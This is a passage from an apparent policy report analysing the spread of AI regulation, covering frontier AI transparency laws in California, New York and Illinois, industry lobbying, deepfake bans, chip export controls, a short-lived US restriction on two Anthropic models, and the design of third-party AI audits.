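Meta complained that SB 1047 was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead.

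OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. He had a point, because OpenAI's argument applied just as well to SB 53, another state law about catastrophic risk, which the company welcomed.

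SB 53's lighter content is the obvious reason for the change, but the political situation was also different. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Companies could no longer count on Congress to block state rules, and a mild California law may have looked better than waiting for a stricter one.

Anthropic's letter shows more clearly which powers worried a developer. An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have created a new regulator that could issue prescriptive guidance and enforce it before any harm occurred. Legislators removed that regulator, and Anthropic came to think the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic's remaining concerns included the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm, and the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors. But it also thought the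 deadline for reporting incidents was too short and the whistleblower protections were too broad, so its complaints were not only about controls.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed further concessions that SB 53's author had made to address opposition. The changes removed audits, which would have started in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

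Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Meta publicly opposed the bill. Government Technology counted them among its largest and most vocal opponents, while the law firm Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* reports that leading AI developers did not publicly oppose it. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes both companies welcoming the law after it was signed, though neither had openly championed it. Praise after a law has passed is weak evidence of what a company's lobbyists wanted beforehand.

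In New York, more of the lobbying happened out of public view. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of an audit requirement from the RAISE Act to months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. But the requirement was already gone by June 2025, when the legislature passed the bill with its release ban intact. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had worked with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties for non-compliance.

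OpenAI's record in Illinois suggests that companies can also accept disclosure in exchange for protection from liability. In April 2026 it backed SB 3444, which combined published safety reports with a liability shield. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objected that companies would get "near total protection from liability" for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anthropic opposed the bill, according to PPC Land. In May, both companies supported SB 315, which includes audits and has no such shield.

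Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls OpenAI's later strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states should pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. On this view, each matching law helps the company because it makes a different and possibly stricter law less likely. Disclosure laws may therefore spread partly because some of the companies they regulate want them to.

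Trade groups fit this account less well because they opposed even the light laws. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners of the Chamber of Progress, which asked Illinois legislators to reject SB 315. A company can stay silent while its trade group opposes a bill, though the group's position may not match every member's.

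Opponents changed their target over time. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified against the bill for the trade association NetChoice and focused on the audit requirement. She asked the committee to delete it if they would not reject the whole bill. She did not specifically object to publishing a framework, which was by then the core requirement of two enacted laws. One would expect this if each further copy of a disclosure duty costs companies little.

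Companies do not reject every form of control. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, and in 2026 Lehane wanted federal experts to lead testing of the most advanced systems to prevent harm. He did not say whether officials could block a model that failed. A single federal process would spare companies ten separate ones, which may be why OpenAI prefers it. Endorsing a strict rule that Congress seems unlikely to pass soon is also easier than endorsing one already awaiting a governor's signature.

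### The case for gathering evidence first

Legislators may also choose disclosure because they do not yet know which safeguards work. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, took roughly this position. A group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley wrote the report and published the final version in June 2025.

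The report recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with older technology such as search engines. Developers know most about this risk because they run the tests. The report compares them with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. If developers publish their assessments and report incidents, outsiders can learn which risks are real before the state decides how to address them.

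The best reply is that waiting is also risky. The Assembly committee quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by nearly 100 experts, which describes an "evidence dilemma". Early safeguards may prove useless or unnecessary, but if capabilities jump suddenly, a government that waited for proof may have no time to respond.

Suppose a safeguard would cost developers $1 billion a year and fully prevent a danger that has a 10% chance of being real. Suppose also that everyone will know in a year whether it is real. A legislature can require the safeguard now, at a cost of $1 billion in the first year, or require disclosure and wait. If the danger is real, a year without the safeguard would do some expected amount of harm. Waiting costs 10% of that amount on average, so it is cheaper only if the harm is below $10 billion. Waiting looks worse if the disclosures reveal nothing useful,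 because the legislature then faces the same choice a year later and has accepted the risk for no gain.

The need to gather evidence is a reasonable argument for disclosure but a much less convincing explanation of what California did, because several concessions in SB 53 reduced the evidence the state would collect. The report recommended independent evaluation, but the final law made it optional. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which excludes many near misses. If they had mainly wanted evidence, they would have had good reason to keep the audits and near-miss reporting and drop something else.

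The argument also applies only for a limited time. In August 2024 Anthropic wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. By that estimate, they could already make sense now. Anthropic had also warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval, so it wanted stronger incentives as well, such as liability or rules for insurers.

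Anthropic published its own legislative proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, in 2025, while the states were debating their bills. CSIS reports that the company intended it for use at state, federal or international level, and only for the largest developers. CSIS ranks it with the Seoul commitments as the lightest of the nine texts it compared. When Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised the law for requiring transparency "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates", The Hill reported. SB 53 lets each company set its own standard, so it lacks much of the harder incentive that Anthropic had called essential a year earlier.

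In Illinois, uncertainty became an argument against auditing what companies disclose. Bos pointed out that no recognised standards exist for auditing frontier safety and no body certifies the auditors. She also said the bill would prohibit models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and asked whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance would be reasonable. The enacted law contains no such ban.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answered that audits do not begin until 2028, and that a legal duty would encourage people to develop the missing standards. Its stronger reply is that the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so nobody has to settle how safe a model should be. That works only if the framework is specific, because an auditor can hardly check a promise that the company "may" consult outside experts.

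### An easy vote

Disclosure also appeals to politicians in fields where the science is settled. The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that legislators keep choosing disclosure because it lets them respond to a public problem at almost no cost to the state's budget. It also divides people less than other rules do, because supporters of free markets can accept that it leaves choices to buyers and sellers, while supporters of regulation see it as protection.

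They also argued that disclosure usually fails because most people do not read or understand it. Their main examples were notices to ordinary people, such as loan terms and medical consent forms. AI safety frameworks are more often read by researchers, journalists and regulators, so their political argument applies to AI better than their pessimism about results does.

Disclosure is also attractive for AI because it does not require the state to judge models. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities law because SB 315 does not give the state the power to say which models are good or bad. Few states have staff who could make that judgement. A state that approved a model would probably share the blame if the model later caused a disaster, whereas a state that only collected the company's assessment could blame the company.

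The voting record supports this explanation less than one might expect. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, according to CNHI, and the Assembly committee had passed SB 53 by 10 to 0. But the stricter SB 1047 also had broad support in California's legislature, and New York's legislature passed a release ban. Disclosure bills may pass because they are an easy vote, but legislators evidently did not find the stricter bills very hard to vote for.

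Lobbyists who lose in a legislature can concentrate on the governor, who can still veto the bill and whom voters tend to hold responsible for the state's economy. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California pressed Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. A governor who has just rejected a strict bill also has a reason to sign a mild one, because signing it answers the criticism that they did nothing.

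### The same people in several places

A different kind of explanation is that some of the same people and companies were behind both the American and European texts, an overlap that CSIS found and calls coevolution. Some of the campaign groups involved also shared funders, and state legislators coordinated their bills.

This may explain why the texts resemble one another, but not why disclosure won. Many of the same people had supported stricter rules, and they seem to have changed their estimate of what could pass more than their views. Wiener wrote both California bills. Bengio supported SB 1047 before working on the European code, and he still insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".

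Even when laws share authors, states may also be copying one another. Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists who wanted a de facto national standard, CNHI reported. The lobbyists were a common influence, but they urged copying, which was possible only because other states had already enacted laws. CSIS's explanation works best for the texts written before September 2025, because no American frontier AI law existed until then.

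### Pressure from Washington

President Trump's order of December 2025 set up the task force to sue states and also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. A governor worried about losing that money might choose disclosure as the less provocative option.

But the order did not exempt disclosure laws. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify onerous state laws, including any that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. The threat may have discouraged other states, but the two most committed went ahead. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its stronger law the following July.

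### Fear of losing to rivals

Opponents of state AI laws often warn that developers will leave or that China will catch up. In its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". California has a lot to lose, since Mintz counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies there.

The argument is strongest against rules that delay a release, because a few months can matter when rivals are launching new models. Moving the head office would not help a developer much if the law applies to any model offered in the state, as New York's does, because the developer would also have to give up its customers there.

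However, opponents made nearly the same argument against disclosure. In his 2025 letter, Lehane warned that inconsistent state standards would help Chinese companies, and compared them to burdening California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. Bos predicted that the Illinois audits would drive development to other states. Industry groups seem to warn of departure whenever they dislike an AI bill, so the frequency of these warnings is weak evidence of which rules are costly.

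Competition can also lead a company to support regulation. A developer that already publishes its framework loses nothing when the law makes its competitors do the same. Anthropic said that SB 315 would set a baseline "that every leading AI developer is expected to meet", and Wiener described SB 53 as creating a level playing field. But a company with expensive safeguards could support a law forcing them on its rivals for the same reason, so this motive does not explain why companies accept disclosure more readily than controls.

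### When disclosure is compelled speech

American constitutional law can make disclosure harder to defend than a control. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, governments can usually require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, unless the duty is unjustified or too burdensome. Courts are more sceptical of laws that make a company express an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a block on California's requirement that online businesses write reports on the risks their services posed to children.

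By that reasoning, different parts of SB 53 carry different risks. A model's release date and languages are plain facts, but its developer's summary of catastrophic risk looks more like the reports on children, because it involves a contested judgement about what might go wrong. California could answer that it only asks developers to summarise assessments they have already made under their own frameworks, and lets them redact trade secrets.

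xAI, the developer that also sued over Colorado's AI law, has challenged a Californian disclosure law directly. In December 2025 it sued over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI argued that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Writing such a summary may cost little, but a company that thinks its choice of data gives it an advantage could lose far more by revealing it. Safety frameworks cause less of this difficulty, since a rival gains little from reading how another company plans to respond to an incident.

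A law requiring a particular safeguard would raise fewer questions about compelled speech than a disclosure rule, because it would regulate what a company does rather than what it must tell the public. If the safeguard restricted a model's answers, though, a developer could still challenge the law on free-speech grounds by arguing that those answers are speech too.

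## Which AI prohibitions and capability controls have spread, and why?

Bans on sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) are among the fastest-spreading AI laws in the United States. Forty-eight states have them, while only three have transparency laws for frontier AI. Export controls on chips and AI technology have spread to a few governments, for security reasons and partly under American pressure. General limits on developing or releasing powerful models have stalled almost everywhere outside China.

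### Two kinds of deepfake law

California, Texas and Virginia passed the first state deepfake laws in 2019 (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025, *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*). Since then, most laws on sexual deepfakes have prohibited making or sharing them, while most laws on election deepfakes have allowed a fake campaign video if a notice tells viewers it was made with AI. Because the same legislatures were regulating the same technology in the same years, comparing the two kinds of law is a fairly good test of whether disclosure spreads faster than prohibition.

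| Date | States with sexual-deepfake laws | States with election-deepfake laws |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |
| Summer 2026 | 48 | 31 |

The figures up to January 2026 come from *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, a page by Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American politics. In the first half of 2025, 13 of the 18 states without a law on sexual deepfakes adopted one (72%), compared with 7 of the 29 without a law on election deepfakes (24%). By August 2026, only Ohio and New Mexico had no law on sexual deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026).

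Some of the laws behind the count of 48 cover only child sexual abuse material, and others cover only intimate images of adults. In January 2026, Ballotpedia found that just 18 of the 46 states had passed laws on both.

Legislators chose to prohibit sexual deepfakes, but for election deepfakes, disclosure rules spread much further than prohibitions. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) cites a June count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, in which 28 of the 31 states with election deepfake laws required disclosure. Only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain election deepfakes even when they carried a warning.

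The most likely reason is that labels help with political deepfakes but not with sexual ones. A fake confession to bribery harms a candidate mainly if voters believe it, so a clear notice removes much of that danger. A fake sexual image humiliates the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake.

Free-speech law also pushed states toward disclosure rules for elections. A satirist challenged California's AB 2839, which prohibited some deceptive election content, and the platforms X and Rumble later joined the litigation. In August 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked the law, holding that it violated the First Amendment, and the state appealed. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* notes that courts have also stalled some other states' laws.

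### Why legislators chose a ban

Low cost may have helped both sexual-deepfake bans and election disclosure laws spread, but it does not explain why the bans spread further. The bans cost AI developers very little because most of them punish the person who makes or shares an image. Election disclosure laws also cost developers little, and a campaign can comply by adding a line of text.

The bans were also easy to write. States already had laws against child sexual abuse material and "revenge porn", the sharing of real intimate images without consent. Many legislatures extended these laws to AI-generated images, as California did with Senate Bill 926, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*. Louisiana wrote a separate law. Amending an existing criminal law requires no new agency, and police and prosecutors already know how to enforce it.

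Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a consumer advocacy group's list of state bills, describes the vast majority of victims of sexual deepfakes as women and children. It also reports that the bills usually had support from both parties. Election-deepfake bills also had support from both parties in every state that passed one, according to a separate Public Citizen list. The larger difference is probably in who opposed the laws. Satirists and platforms could defend election deepfakes as political speech, but hardly anyone wants to defend sexual deepfakes.

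The spread of these bans fits the theory that simple laws on salient issues move fastest. Unlike the frontier AI laws, the bans show no partisan pattern, and almost every state, Republican or Democratic, has a sexual-deepfake law. It is harder to tell whether states copied one another. Image generators became cheap everywhere at about the same time, which could explain much of the spread without copying. In 2025, legislators in all 50 states introduced bills on sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState.

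States moved more slowly when they tried to regulate companies. By October 2025, Public Citizen listed six bills that put duties on platforms, and only California and Florida had enacted one. By then, the bans on individuals had reached 46 states. Industry resistance may be part of the reason, but so is Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from most liability for what users post. In 2025, the same judge who blocked AB 2839 relied on Section 230 to stop California from enforcing another election-deepfake law against X and Rumble.

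Congress can change its own statutes, and it regulated platforms through the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid notice. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*. Congress left the state laws in place, and at least 13 states passed their first such law between the start of 2025 and July. Congress has not passed a comparable law on election deepfakes.

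Other countries have also criminalised sexual deepfakes. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 made it an offence to share them without consent. In 2024 Australia created a similar offence, and South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch them. An EU directive from the same year gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing them. These laws bind users, as most of the American ones do.

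### The EU's ban on the systems themselves

The EU has gone further and banned certain AI systems. The July 2026 amendments that delayed the AI Act's risk controls also added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. According to AKOS, companies may not sell, put into service or use AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or that generate child sexual abuse material.

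The ban covers "nudifier" apps, which exist to undress people in photographs. According to Orrick, it also covers any system where such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. A general image generator that undresses a photographed person whenever a user asks is probably illegal, even if the company selling it never intended that use. If the company adds filters that block nearly all such requests, and a determined user once gets around them, the company has a good argument that it complied.

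For general image generators, the ban therefore works as a duty to build safeguards, and a court or regulator can decide whether those safeguards are good enough. American governors removed that kind of judgement about safeguards from the frontier AI laws. The AI Act's highest fines apply to prohibited practices, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's prohibition is the strongest counterexample among the narrow bans because it binds developers directly. But it covers output that most large developers already try to block, so it costs them little revenue. It is also too new for there to be any evidence on enforcement, and other governments have had little time to copy it.

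Narrow limits have spread in a few other areas. *California's AI laws are setting national trend* (Maclachlan, 2025) reports that Illinois, Nevada and Utah have restricted the use of chatbots as substitutes for mental health care. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots, because he thought its content bans were so strict that they could stop children from using AI tools at all. He signed SB 243, a milder bill that requires safeguards. A ban on one use seems to lose support when it threatens a general-purpose product.

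### Chip controls and American pressure

Export controls on chips limit who can build powerful AI systems. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. If the United States had acted alone, American equipment makers would have lost sales to foreign rivals. Some essential equipment also comes only from abroad, including the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, which the Dutch company ASML makes.

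After months of American diplomacy, Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own export controls in 2023. Japan's took effect in July and covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands began requiring export licenses for some advanced lithography machines in September. In December 2024 the United States extended its rules to more equipment made abroad but exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption gave both countries a further reason to keep their controls.

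Like the rules against money laundering, these controls need outside pressure to spread, because a country can profit by staying out. American chip controls also apply to foreign companies without any new foreign law, because they cover certain chips made abroad with American technology.

The United States has kept tightening its chip export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers data centres anywhere that rent computing power to Chinese companies. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800,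 so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American-owned companies. In it, the agency also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This is coercion as diffusion researchers use the term, though it may lead other countries to police American rules better rather than pass new laws.

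The United States, however, has dropped its export controls on the models themselves. In January 2025, President Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed that control.

### Eighteen days of controls on Mythos and Fable

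In between, the US government did briefly restrict two models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreign employees in the United States. Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more safeguards, and Anthropic had released it for general use. Officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards and get help with cyberattacks.

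Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was legally novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

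Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it suspended access to Fable 5 for everyone. A restriction on foreign users can therefore block everyone, at least until the company builds a way to check nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the evidence against its safeguards narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

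On 26 June the government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and it planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard bypass is (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

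The episode shows that an American official can stop the distribution of a model within hours. It is poor evidence that capability controls spread, since the order applied to one company, lasted 18 days and ended in voluntary cooperation. But it may have changed other developers' behaviour. On 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Mayer Brown does not report any order requiring it to do so.

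### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft covers technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters. It would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

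The draft's stricter controls are still a proposal, but one duty began at once. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and to name the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. The notice mentions no power to refuse a registration, so for now this is a reporting duty. By 22 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, according to a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television.

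China's approach is almost the reverse of the June directive, which restricted remote access to two models in the United States' case. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that China would leave access through websites, apps and programming interfaces open. China wants more control over the transfer of the technology itself, which the United States stopped trying to control in November.

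China's proposal came four months after the American directive, but the timing is weak evidence of copying. China already had an export list to amend, and the ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The two governments more likely responded to the same rivalry, in which each wants to keep valuable technology from the other.

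### Limits on releasing models at all

China is also the main country with a general control on releasing AI services to its own public. Its August 2023 rules require generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Guidance from 2024 tells companies to test whether a service refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. By the end of that year, the regulator had registered 302 services.

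The 2023 rules grew out of earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and the Carnegie Endowment traces the origins of those earlier rules. A central purpose was to control political content, so the system is only partly comparable to Western proposals to reduce catastrophic risk. It also depends on a regulator that can already keep an unapproved service off the domestic internet.

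No other country appears to have copied this system. Vietnam's assessments of high-risk systems follow the EU's AI Act instead. India came close in March 2024, when its technology ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to the public. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

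Other general limits, including the release bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, have spread little further. The EU is a partial exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. That power applies after release, and providers do not need advance approval.

Domestic release limits lack some advantages that helped the other controls. With small amendments, prosecutors could apply old criminal laws to sexual deepfakes, and export officials in Washington and Beijing could act under existing trade laws without new legislation. A legislature that wants to limit releases usually has to create the legal power first, against opposition from companies that employ its constituents. The people these limits would protect are also unknown, because the disaster the limits are meant to prevent has not happened.

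The restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 briefly seemed to change this in Washington. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said afterwards that the administration was studying an order under which models with security risks would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS reports that the order President Trump issued on 2 June created a voluntary programme instead. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to issue an order against Anthropic. In a statement, Anthropic objected to the Commerce order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law.

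## Do transparency rules lead to stricter rules or take their place?

Transparency laws for frontier AI have so far led to stronger checks on what companies disclose, but not to any state law that limits which models they may release. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and in September 2026 California passed two laws on who may carry out AI audits. Members of Congress have proposed much stricter measures, including a power to suspend dangerous models. But the main federal proposals would also stop states from adding rules of their own.

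One hypothesis is that disclosure rules lead to stricter ones. Published safety plans and incident reports give legislators evidence, agencies hire people who can read these documents, and auditors and researchers gain an interest in stricter rules. The rival hypothesis is that disclosure rules take the place of stricter ones. A government that has passed a law about AI catastrophes can tell voters that it has acted, and companies can ask it to wait and see how the law works before adding to it.

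A transparency law is a stepping stone if it raises the chance that a jurisdiction adopts a control on powerful models within, say, five years, and a substitute if it lowers that chance. Nobody can observe what California's chance would have been without its transparency law. Comparing California with Ohio doesn't solve the problem, since a state worried enough about AI to require disclosure was probably more likely to adopt a control anyway.

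If privacy law is a guide, stricter rules can take a long time to follow transparency rules. California passed its comprehensive privacy law almost 16 years after its breach notification law, and 26 states still have only a breach notification law.

### When disclosure improves and when it decays

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argued that many start out weak, because legislators pass them as compromises, and that some then decay. Each company that must disclose bears a noticeable cost, so it has reason to lobby for exemptions and look for loopholes. The people who could use the information each gain only a little and rarely organise.

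In their account, a disclosure system improves when it covers more, becomes more accurate and attracts more users. This is more likely if organised groups rely on the information, if some of the disclosing companies benefit from better disclosure, or if a crisis exposes what is missing. For example, Congress required American companies to publish accounts after the 1929 stock market crash. In 2002, after accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board to oversee auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts.

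Frontier AI disclosure has some of the same advantages. Researchers and advocacy groups already read safety frameworks closely, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois law. But most of these readers cannot punish a developer the way investors can, by selling shares. Incident reports, which may be the most useful documents, go to state agencies in confidence.

Disclosure rules can also improve for decades without turning into limits on what companies may do. American securities law still mostly lets a company sell risky shares if it describes the risks honestly. Evidence that AI transparency laws are getting stronger therefore does not yet show that they lead to limits on AI models.

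### How the audit clause came back

The requirement for an independent audit is the best provision to follow, because legislators kept adding and removing it.

| Bill | Audit clause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Yearly | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| New York RAISE Act, early version | Yes | Legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill in June 2025 |
| California SB 53, 2025 draft | From 2030 | Legislators removed the clause before final passage |
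| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Yearly from 2028 | Enacted |

Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of frontier developers (DLA Piper, 2026). The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (ChatAI, *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*), so House Republicans supported it too. Governor JB Pritzker signed it even though the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

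The order of events fits the stepping-stone hypothesis, that transparency rules lead to stricter ones, fairly well. By 2026 California already required large developers to write a safety framework and follow it, so Illinois legislators could present their audit requirement as a way to check whether developers were following their frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

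But legislators did not need a transparency law to think of audits. SB 1047 combined the framework and the audit in one bill, and California's legislature passed it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 had also made the dangers of frontier models more concrete, and two leading developers supported the Illinois bill. Either could have helped the audit clause pass even if California had never enacted SB 53.

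### What an Illinois auditor can judge

The auditor mainly decides whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and transparency reports. This is a little broader than checking whether the company kept its own promises. In the text the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage, that section also requires the framework to cover ten topics and prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk.

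Suppose a developer commits in its framework to have outside experts try to get help with a biological weapon from every new model, and to release the model only if fewer than 1% of their attempts succeed. The auditor can ask for the test records. If the experts never tested the model, or if 3% of their attempts succeeded and the developer released it anyway, the auditor must describe the deviation and explain the reasons for it. If 0.8% succeeded, the developer complied, and the auditor has no authority to decide that the 1% limit was too high.

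One of the ten topics comes close to that question. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model. An auditor can check that the review took place and the right people took part. But the law doesn't define "adequate", so a careful review could reach a reckless conclusion and still pass.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. For example, a safety team that can be overruled without any record would look like a weak control even if no model had yet caused harm.

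To limit conflicts of interest, the law bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial stake in each other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

Outsiders will learn less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. In the bill's text before final passage, the state agency and the attorney general also receive only a redacted copy, so they may have to sue to see the rest.

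The audit is also limited because it takes place only once a year and the developer can release a model without waiting for it. If a company releases a model in February in breach of its framework and the auditor discovers this in December, customers will have had the model for ten months.

Audits also give companies a stronger reason to write vague frameworks, because an auditor is more likely than a journalist to discover a broken promise. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. Such standards would remove much of the incentive to promise little, but they would also let the state judge whether a framework is adequate, a power that governors have so far kept out of these laws.

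### California regulates the auditors first

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that deal with auditors rather than AI developers. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop a way to designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency's procedures must allow it to consider suspending an organisation for reasons including conflicts of interest, misleading statements and poor cybersecurity.

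Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called the framework voluntary. A developer might still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A company could then use a favourable audit to defend itself, and whether that is helpful or harmful depends on how rigorous the audit was.

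AB 1405, the companion law, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits the law covers. The official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators softened the bill. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in its audit.

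California will have rules for auditors before it requires any frontier developer to use one. This is nearly the opposite order from Illinois, which will require audits in 2028 without an auditor registry of its own. California's approach makes it easier to add an audit requirement later, since opponents could no longer object that nobody certifies the auditors. It also lets the state appear to have dealt with auditing while developers still decide whether to be audited.

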